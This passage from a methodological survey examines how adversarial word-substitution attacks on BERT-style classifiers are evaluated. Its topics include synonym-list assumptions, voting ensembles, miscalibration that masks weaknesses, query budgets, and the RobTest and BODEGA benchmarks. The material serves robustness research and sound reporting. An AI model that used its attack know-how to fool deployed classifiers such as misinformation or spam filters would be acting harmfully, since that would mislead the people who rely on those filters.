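| Query limit for a text of average length | 2,200 (44 words) | 10,400 (208 words) |

It reports four metrics: clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the average number of queries.

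Li and colleagues chose the limit of 50 synonyms by attacking undefended BERT with longer and longer lists. Accuracy under attack fell as the lists grew, but barely changed beyond 50 synonyms. The query limit hardly restricts a greedy search but penalises slower methods. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm performed poorly under it in preliminary runs, so the benchmark leaves them out and measures resistance only to greedy searches.

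As with TextFooler, it is unclear whether the similarity limit of 0.84 applies to cosine or angular similarity. The paper describes a limit on cosine similarity, but the benchmark's code is based on TextAttack, which uses angular similarity.

### When the defence knows the attacker's synonyms

Some defences need their own synonym list. DNE and ASCC train the model on blends of a word's vector with the vectors of its synonyms. SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym swaps, and combines the answers. If the attack takes its substitutes from the same list, the defence has prepared the model for exactly the words the attack can use.

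The assumption is explicit in certified defences, which prove that no allowed change can alter the prediction. Let S_D(x) be the set of texts that the defender's list can produce from x. The certificate states that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S_D(x).

The proof covers an attack only if every text the attack can produce is also in S_D(x). Suppose the defender's list offers "artificial" and "forced" for "contrived", and the attacker's list also has "engineered". The proof doesn't apply to a text that replaces "contrived" with "engineered". According to Li and colleagues, all existing certified defences except RanMASK assumed that the defender knows how the attacker finds synonyms.

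The papers that introduced SAFER, DNE and ASCC all tested these defences with shared lists. Li and colleagues measured how much the shared lists helped by attacking each defence with TextFooler on AG News, first with a shared list and then with separate ones. Undefended BERT had an accuracy of 19.1% under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, shared list | Accuracy under attack, separate lists | Gain over undefended BERT, shared | Gain, separate |
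|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 27.5 points | 12.7 points |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 25.8 points | 9.6 points |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 19.9 points | 9.1 points |

Each defence lost more than half of its gain when the attacker and defender used separate synonym lists. Part of the loss may come from the quality of the defender's list, because the defences had to use ordinary GloVe vectors while the attacks used counter-fitted ones. However, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The defences might do even worse against a list that overlapped less with their own.

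Li and colleagues recommend testing with separate synonym lists for attack and defence because a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. That is the right test for a claim about attackers in general. A shared list tests the narrower claim that the model resists substitutions from that particular list, which can matter in practice because many attacks use the same public word vectors. Publishing results from both tests shows how much of the defence's gain depends on knowing the attacker's list.

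### Which gains held up

With separate synonym lists, SAFER's advantage shrank on AG News but remained large on IMDB. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two defences that need no synonym list.

| | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
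| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the model's predictions for them. On AG News, it beats another defence, FreeLB++, by 7.7 points against BERT-Attack but trails FreeLB++ by 13.6 points against TextFooler. If researchers tested only one of these attacks, their choice of attack would determine which defence appeared better.

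Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++ by modifying an older method, FreeLB. FreeLB finds small changes to the word vectors that increase the model's error, then trains the model on them. FreeLB++ removes the limit on the size of these changes and takes more steps to find them. This raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.6% to 51.5%. FreeLB++'s lead over the older defences calls for some caution, because Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News, the number that gave the highest accuracy under attack, but took the older defences' settings largely from the original papers.

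### Voting ensembles and missing scores

SAFER and RanMASK can combine the results for the altered copies by averaging their logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its confidence, or by voting, which counts only how many copies receive each label. The choice greatly affects accuracy against TextFooler. In the benchmark's AG News tests, RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden keeps an accuracy of 68.6% with voting but only 21.5% with averaging, barely more than undefended BERT's 19.1%. SAFER's accuracy is 78.6% with voting and 31.8% with averaging.

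Most attacks rely on small changes in the score, which voting can hide. Suppose a model classifies 100 copies of a review as "negative", each with 90% confidence, and a substitution lowers the confidence to 70%. If the defence averages the confidences, the score falls, so TextFooler keeps the substitution and moves on to the next word. If the defence counts votes, all 100 copies still count as "negative" and the score stays at 100%. TextFooler then discards the substitution, even if one more change would have flipped the label.

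Li and colleagues say that comparing voting ensembles with other defences may be unfair, because researchers lacked effective attacks on voting ensembles. They recommend using averaging for comparisons. The figures don't prove that the voting version has every weakness of the averaging version, since the two can label the same text differently. Researchers could check by finding adversarial texts that fool the averaging version and submitting them to the voting version.

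### How extreme confidence hides a model's weaknesses

A single model can mislead an attack in much the same way if its confidence is nearly always the same. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose and also found it as a side effect of a published training method. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the inputs for which it reports 80% confidence. Confidence scores can be badly wrong in a miscalibrated model even when its labels are right.

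The simplest way to distort the scores is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c/T) / Σ exp(l_i/T),

where l_c is the logit for label c and the sum runs over all labels. Changing T never changes which label has the highest probability. With two labels whose logits differ by d, the probability of the leading label is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

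Suppose d is 4 and a substitution lowers it to 2. At T = 1, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881, which shows that the substitution moved the text closer to misclassification. At T = 0.1, it falls from 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds both numbers to exactly 1, so the substitution appears to have no effect. The label still flips when d falls below zero, just as it does at T = 1.

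For two labels, P always falls when d falls, so with unlimited numerical precision an attack would rank its candidates in the same order at every temperature. Rounding is therefore probably an important part of the effect in this case. Raina and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to a lack of sensitivity that makes the search noisy.

They also tested DDi-AT, a method from image recognition. It made their models almost 100% confident, and in further experiments they traced this to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, produced the same overconfidence and a similar apparent gain.

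To expose the illusion, Raina and colleagues recalibrated a copy of the model, choosing the temperature that best fitted the correct labels of a separate set of texts. They ran the attack on this copy and tested the original model on the resulting adversarial texts. The table shows the original model's accuracy on texts found without and with recalibration. The models are versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the data are the MR film reviews.

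| Model | Mean confidence | TextFooler: before | After | PWWS: before | After | DeepWordBug: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Same model, low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
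| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

DDi-AT seemed to triple accuracy under TextFooler, but almost all of the gain disappeared after recalibration. The apparent gain under BAE was smaller. DDi-AT's accuracy under that attack was 39.2% before recalibration and 31.8% after, compared with 31.4% for ordinary training. The low-temperature model is the clearest case of a false gain, because it assigns the same labels as the ordinary model and so cannot be more robust.

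Ordinary recalibration, which fits the temperature to the correct labels, does not always work. Raina and colleagues made another model so underconfident that it gave its chosen label a probability barely above 50%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%, and ordinary recalibration lowered this only to 31.5%. Searching for the temperature at which the attack did best lowered it to 22.0%. That search is slower, so they recommend ordinary recalibration as the minimum for every robustness test.

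Some gains remain after recalibration. When Raina and colleagues used a temperature of 200 during training, accuracy after recalibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. Li and colleagues' protocol has no recalibration step, so distorted confidence may have contributed to some of the gains they measured.

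### Does adversarial training make models more robust?

The simplest form of adversarial training adds successful adversarial texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Three early experiments gave conflicting results on whether it works.

| | Alzantot and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data | LSTM on IMDB | BERT on MR and SNLI | BERT on MR |
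| Texts added | 1,000 from the genetic attack | TextFooler's successes on the training sets | 7,382 from TextFooler or 825 from TFAdjusted |
| Training runs | Not stated | Not stated | Five for each training set |
| Result | No added robustness | Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI | No significant change |

Alzantot and colleagues added adversarial texts equal to only 4% of the 25,000 training reviews. They attribute the defence's failure to the diversity of their attack's changes, which would make them hard to learn from a sample.

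Jin and colleagues also found that TextFooler had to change more words after the retraining (21.0% on MR, up from 16.7%). They present the experiment as preliminary. Even if the result holds, the retrained model is still easy to fool. If clean accuracy stayed at 86.0%, TextFooler's success rate on MR fell only from 86.6% to about 78%.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues comes closest to a repeat, using the same type of model, the same film reviews and TextFooler as one of the attacks. They trained BERT on the original data and on each enlarged set, using five random seeds (starting values for the random choices made in training). They then attacked each model with TextFooler and TFAdjusted on 1,000 test reviews. Robustness varied considerably between seeds and between epochs (passes through the training data). Training on TextFooler's examples lowered clean accuracy, while training on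 TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each training set and seen an increase by chance. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The gain on MR was 7.2 points, more than twice the sampling error of about 3 points for 1,000 test reviews, but that error does not include differences between training runs. If, for illustration, accuracy under attack varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points. A defence with no effect would then show a gain of at least 7.2 points about 15% of the time.

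Assuming the same variation, the 95% margin for the difference between two five-seed averages is about 7 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. The experiment also did not cover SNLI, where Jin and colleagues reported their other gain.

Later results make it unlikely that adversarial training never helps. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, adding adversarial examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%, but raised its accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB only from 5.8% to 7.4%. They don't report how much these results varied across training runs. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with examples from DeepWordBug, accuracy rose by 17 points against DeepWordBug but by less than 5 against TextFooler. This suggests that the gain can depend heavily on training with the same attack used in testing, much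 as DNE's gain depends on having the right synonyms. That dependence doesn't explain the null result of Morris and colleagues, who trained and tested on examples from the same attacks.

### A larger budget removes most of a gain

Adversarial training can also make an attack take more work without stopping it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured this on a dense retriever in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. The attack took an irrelevant passage and inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words until the passage ranked first.

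They compared an ordinary retriever with one they had trained against this kind of edit, using two sizes of beam search. The smaller search kept the best eight versions of the passage at each step, tried eight changes to each and ran for up to 128 steps. The larger one used sixteen versions, sixteen changes and up to 512 steps, so it could score about 131,000 texts rather than 8,200.

| | Smaller search | Larger search |
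|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Success rate, adversarially trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |
| Apparent benefit of the training | 62.9 points | 21.7 points |

If only the smaller search had been used, the training would seem to have nearly solved the problem. The training still helped under the larger search, where the attack needed an average of 263 steps against the trained retriever and 63 against the ordinary one, counting failures as 512 steps. That difference would matter if each attempt cost the attacker money or risked detection.

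The exact figures don't apply to word substitution. A garbled irrelevant passage is still irrelevant, so this attack can keep editing without a similarity limit. Word substitution has a finite search space, so an attack's success rate must eventually stop rising. If a defence still has an advantage at that point, it has removed some of the label-flipping texts from the space, or at least kept that type of search from finding them.

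### Checks before crediting a gain

A defence should pass these checks before anyone concludes that it makes a model more robust:

- The same attack program, with the same limits and test texts, runs against the defended and the undefended model. Clean accuracy has not dropped enough to cancel the benefit.
- The gain appears under several attacks, including at least one that supplied no training examples. If it appears only under the attack used for training, the claim should name that attack.
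- If the defence uses a synonym list, the gain remains when the attacker uses another. Otherwise the defence protects only against the list it knows.
- The gain survives recalibration and, for ensembles, averaging instead of voting. The final count uses the original defended model's labels for the adversarial texts that the attack finds.
- Texts that fool the undefended model do not fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does. If they do, the direct attack is missing weaknesses that exist, and its low success rate is no evidence of robustness.
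- The gain persists as the query budget grows, preferably until both success rates level off. If it shrinks steadily, the defence has raised the cost of an attack, and the result should give that cost.
- The average gain over several training runs is larger than the variation between runs.

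## What to report so that results can be compared

Readers can make these checks only if they know how the researchers ran the attack. Several proposals for common practice each make a different part of the experiment comparable.

Morris and colleagues want researchers to change one part of an attack at a time. For example, a paper that introduces a new search method should test it under existing constraints, which modular toolkits such as TextAttack make easy. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) goes further by prescribing which kinds of change to test, and provides a toolkit called RobTest. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that detect misinformation, with its own data and score.

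| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Modular toolkits | How the parts of an attack fit together | The settings of every part, the victim model, the data and the budget |
| RobTest | Eight kinds of change, a greedy search, two metrics | The victim model, the dataset and the weight of each level of change |
| BODEGA | Four tasks with their data, the attacker's access, the score | The attack, its constraints and the number of queries |

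Separating search from constraints makes comparisons fair within a paper, but not between papers. If one paper compares two searches at a word threshold of 0.7 and another does so at 0.9, both comparisons are sound, but readers cannot compare success rates across the two papers.

### RobTest and the weight of small changes

Chen and colleagues object to testing a model with a single attack, because a model that handles unusual word endings may still fail on typos. RobTest gives separate scores for typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, substitutes from a language model, word endings, changes of syntax, and irrelevant text at the end. It can make these changes blindly, using the victim model's confidence scores, or using its gradients. Chen and colleagues used only the first two settings in their main experiments, because gradients had shown no advantage in pilot runs.

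For each input, RobTest produces many altered versions at several levels of change. The worst-case score is the share of inputs for which the model gets every version right, and the average score is the mean share of versions it gets right. Chen and colleagues generated "at least 100" versions per input and level, which is too vague for the worst-case score because each added version is another chance to fail. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each version wrong, independently of the others, its chance of failing at least once is 63% with 100 versions and 87% with 200.

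RobTest then combines the scores for the different levels. Let θ₁ to θₙ be the scores from the highest level of change to the lowest. The final score is Vₙ, where

V₁ = θ₁ and Vₜ = β·Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·θₜ for t = 2 to n.

With five levels and the paper's β of 0.5, the weights are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, from the heaviest changes to the lightest. The lightest changes count most because heavily altered texts are less often valid. Suppose a model scores 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at those levels. Its final score is 64% with a β of 0.5, 83% with 0.2 and 32% with 0.8, so a RobTest score is hard to interpret without its β.

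In the formula as printed, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts. Chen and colleagues write that it puts more, and they consider that emphasis essential for high-stakes uses. Someone who followed their advice for a high-stakes classifier would therefore get the most favorable of the three scores.

The weighting also can't make up for the differences in validity between kinds of change. Three annotators judged 50 successful examples of each kind at each level. These are the shares they found valid for the three kinds that alter whole words:

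| Words changed | Synonyms | Language-model substitutes | Word endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% | 98% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 98% |

More than half of the synonym examples were invalid even at the lightest level, which accounts for half of the final score. A poor score for synonyms may therefore largely reflect bad synonyms, unlike a poor score for word endings, which points to real errors. Chen and colleagues suggest using such human ratings as weights in later versions.

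### BODEGA and its composite score

BODEGA covers hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact checking and rumours, with about 400 texts to attack in each task. Przybyła and colleagues see no clear way to choose a similarity threshold that suits all four. They let similarity lower the score gradually instead of rejecting texts below a cutoff. For an original text x and a changed text x′,

BODEGA score = Con(x, x′) × Sem(x, x′) × Char(x, x′).

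- Con, the confusion score, is 1 if the model's prediction changes and 0 if it does not.
- Sem, the semantic score, is the similarity in meaning according to BLEURT, a model that compares sentences, limited to values between 0 and 1.
- Char, the character score, is 1 − L/M. L is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and M is the length of the longer text.

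The benchmark averages this product over all attacked texts, with failed attacks counting as 0. Two attacks on BERT in the rumour task show what the average can hide:

| | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | 41% | 23% |
| Mean semantic score of successes | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Mean character score of successes | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| BODEGA score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Queries per text | 657 | 233 |

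Multiplying the first three rows gives 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.91 = 0.160 for TextFooler and 0.23 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.159 for DeepWordBug. A product of averages can differ from the average of the products, but here both products round to the published score. TextFooler changes almost twice as many predictions, but DeepWordBug's texts stay much closer to the originals.

If successful texts had to meet a minimum semantic score, the ranking of the two attacks would depend on the minimum chosen. Suppose, for simplicity, that every successful text had its attack's mean semantic score. Raising the minimum from 0.4 to 0.6 would then cut TextFooler's success rate from 41% to 0%, while the other attack's would stay at 23%. The composite score needs no threshold, but it fixes the trade-off between similarity and success, since halving the similarity lowers the score as much as halving the number of successes.

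Przybyła and colleagues publish the components of the BODEGA score beside the composite, so readers can see the trade-offs between them. The composite is still easy to mistake for a success rate. In their discussion, they write that DeepWordBug works in 25% of cases on hyperpartisan news and 26% on fact checking. Those figures are its BODEGA scores, but in their results the attack changed 33% and 31% of predictions.

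BODEGA's confusion score differs from the usual attack success rate. In the untargeted setting, it covers all texts and counts any change of prediction, even from a wrong label to the right one. The targeted setting is closer to common practice because it attacks only non-credible texts that the model has classified correctly.

The composite BODEGA score does give a low score to attacks that succeed by destroying the text. SCPN, which paraphrases the whole input, changed 82% of predictions on hyperpartisan news, the second-highest share among eight attacks. Its mean semantic score was 0.09 and its mean character score 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounds to zero.

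A high score doesn't guarantee a valid example, however. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of four tasks in BERT-Attack's run against a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. One came from fact checking, where the model judges whether a passage supports a claim. The passage dated a film to 1986, and the attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. That edit altered one character in about 260, giving a character score of 0.996, but the passage now contradicted the claim.

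The score can also be too harsh. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ranked six teams by BODEGA score and had people judge 100 successful texts from each. The team that came last had replaced characters with look-alikes, such as "l" with "1", but its texts ranked high for preserving meaning in the human evaluation.

### One fixed standard or settings for each use?

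The best precedent for a fixed standard comes from image recognition. *RobustBench* (2020) tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that had improved on almost all of the original evaluations in an earlier large study. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues make a similar case for gradient-based attacks in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). They attribute unreliable results to mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets, and they built a benchmark that runs every attack under the same conditions. A shared standard also stops researchers from choosing the threshold that most favours their method.

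Defences may adapt to a standard set of attacks, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences. A standard set can also become outdated. Research on text already uses the attacks that toolkits happen to include as an informal standard. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its method with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all at least five years old at the time, and gives TextAttack's limited support for newer attacks as a reason.

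No single set of constraints fits every attacker, which is the reason to choose settings that suit a stated use. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone disguising a plagiarised paper, who needs correct grammar. People who download an illegal PDF, by contrast, may know that someone has altered it and not mind. Even preserving the meaning can be the wrong rule. If a classifier separates Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Query budgets also vary because some online services allow far more attempts than others, so BODEGA sets no query limit.

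A fixed standard is the better basis for claiming that one attack or defence outperforms another, because without it each new paper has to rerun all its predecessors. Li and colleagues used one protocol for eleven defences, which shows that a fixed standard is feasible for text. A claim about whether a particular spam filter is safe needs that filter's query limit and a test of whether its readers would still understand the message. Researchers can run both the standard test and one for a particular use, since the latter mostly requires different settings in the same program. They should choose the settings for the intended use before they see the results, because otherwise they could use it to justify a favourable threshold.

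### A record in the order of a run

Neither approach works if readers can't tell which settings the researchers used. The record below lists these choices in the order researchers make them.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Code version | Program, release or commit, recipe name, and every default that was changed |
| Victim checkpoint | The model file itself or a permanent link, its maximum input length, and its accuracy on the attacked sample |
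| Data and selection rule | Dataset version, split, identifiers of the inputs, and how the researchers chose them |
| Substitution source | Word vectors, thesaurus or language model, with its version and the maximum number of candidates |
| Constraints | For each one, the encoder or other tool, formula and threshold; how much text it compares; and whether it uses the original or the previous version |
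| Word ranking | Deletion, unknown token, gradient or another rule |
| Budget and counting rule | Limit per input, and whether the count includes ranking queries and failed attacks |
| Metric denominator | Number of inputs, number correct before the attack, and number flipped |
| Seeds | Seeds for training and search, number of runs, and spread of the results |
| Human check | Question, number of texts and raters, whether raters saw the original, and share judged valid |
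| Saved outputs | For every input, including failures: both texts, predictions, scores and number of queries |

Most of this fits in a configuration file that the program can save automatically. The paper itself needs to include at least the settings that could reverse its main comparison, such as the query budget. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, TextBugger succeeded on 42.5% of inputs under a "tiny" query budget and TextFooler on 26.2%. Under a "tight" budget they were almost level, at 75.2% and 74.7%. Under a "moderate" budget TextFooler led by 96.1% to 78.4%. A paper that reported only one of these pairs, without its budget, would mislead readers about which attack is stronger.

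The counting rule matters when attacks have different access to the model. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks on websites, reports that A2T, an attack that ranks words by their gradients, used an average of 6.93 queries on one dataset and 56.72 on another. It warns that these counts cannot be compared directly with the query budgets of black-box attacks, because A2T also gets information from the gradients.

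### Two success rates for TextFooler on MR

A full record would help to explain why Morris and colleagues report a success rate for TextFooler against BERT on MR of 86.6% in their main results but 91.1% in their comparison of search methods. Here is the record for both figures, as far as the paper allows:

| Field | 86.6% | 91.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Program not stated | TextAttack, version not stated |
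| Victim checkpoint | BERT-base fine-tuned on MR; file not identified | BERT fine-tuned on MR; file not identified |
| Data and selection rule | 1,000 examples; 90/10 split; chosen samples in the online repository | 1,000 samples; not stated whether they are the same ones |
| Substitution source | Counter-fitted embeddings; number of neighbours not stated | Same |
| Constraints | Word cosine of 0.5; Universal Sentence Encoder, threshold not stated | TextFooler's constraints, with no further values |
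| Word ranking | By importance; rule not stated | Same |
| Budget and counting rule | Not stated | No limit stated; average of 77.0 queries; counting rule not stated |
| Metric denominator | Inputs attacked; the general definition assumes correct predictions | Same |
| Seeds | Not stated for this run | Not stated for this run |
| Human check | Mean meaning rating of 3.37; 100 examples with ten ratings each | None reported |
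| Saved outputs | Repository with code, samples and survey results | No separate outputs mentioned |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 4.5 percentage points, because the 95% margin of error for the difference between two separate samples of 1,000 would be about 3 points. If both results came from the same sample, sampling error could not explain any of the gap.

A change of denominator can't account for the gap alone unless the model's clean accuracy was far from what others have measured. Suppose that 86.6% is the share of correctly classified reviews that flipped, and 91.1% is the share of all reviews that the model got wrong after the attack. The clean accuracy would then have to be

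(100 − 91.1)/(100 − 86.6) = 66%.

If 86.6% is instead the share of all reviews that flipped, clean accuracy would have to be about 95% under either of the other two definitions of 91.1%, but Jin and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 86.0% for their BERT on MR.

Explaining the gap would require the program and version behind the 86.6%, the checkpoint and review identifiers for both runs, and the complete constraint settings. The first question is where the 86.6% came from, because it equals the rate implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies. The match does not prove that the number was copied, and the paper does not explain the gap.

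Saved outputs would make it quicker to find out why two runs gave different results. Someone could match the runs review by review and compare the predictions on the unchanged texts. Different predictions for the same review would suggest different checkpoints or preprocessing. If the predictions and scores agreed but the final texts did not, the attack program or its settings would be the likely cause. Reviews that appear in only one run would show how much the choice of sample contributed.

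### What four recent papers state

Four papers serve here as examples, not a survey, of how researchers now describe such experiments. *PivotAttack* (2026) introduces an attack that uses only the predicted label, without confidence scores. *RTD-Guard* (2026) presents a method for detecting altered texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) proposes a defence, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares existing models. The table lists only some of the details they state, so a paper may include details that are missing from the table.

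| Paper | Fields stated |
|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | Victim type; datasets; query budgets from 50 to 500; sentence encoder and grammar checker used to assess the texts |
| *RTD-Guard* | Toolkit (TextAttack); names of the four attacks |
| *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* | Victim types; 1,000 randomly sampled test inputs per dataset; definitions of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack |
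| *Differential Robustness* | Victim types and sizes; datasets; software (PromptBench); formula and denominator of the robustness score |

Readers need to know the query budget to interpret the results in *PivotAttack*. Limited to 100 queries and without access to confidence scores, its attack succeeds on 9.7% of inputs against BERT on Yelp, compared with 5.8% to 7.4% for the five competing attacks. TextFooler's success rate on the same dataset is 93.2%. *PivotAttack* also claims better text quality than its competitors, although the competing attack TextHacker has a lower rate of grammatical errors (0.27 compared with 0.31).

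Naming an attack and a toolkit, as *RTD-Guard* does, doesn't specify which version was used, and a short description can mislead. The paper describes TFAdjusted as TextFooler with additional fluency and grammar constraints, but omits the much stricter similarity thresholds, which caused most of the drop in success. Anyone rebuilding the attack from this description alone would get one that succeeds far more often than the original TFAdjusted.

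*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* defines its score as 1 minus the number of successful attacks divided by "the total number of attack attempts". To convert this score into accuracy under attack, readers also need to know whether inputs that the model already misclassified count as attempts. The paper describes BERT-Attack as masking each word before using BERT to find substitutes, but the original attack deliberately leaves the word visible. Readers would need the code to find out which method produced the results.

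*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* states its sample size and metrics clearly, but it gives the number of attacks as five and lists only four: the 2018 genetic attack, PWWS, particle swarm optimisation and TextFooler. A saved configuration file would show whether the list omits an attack or the number is wrong.
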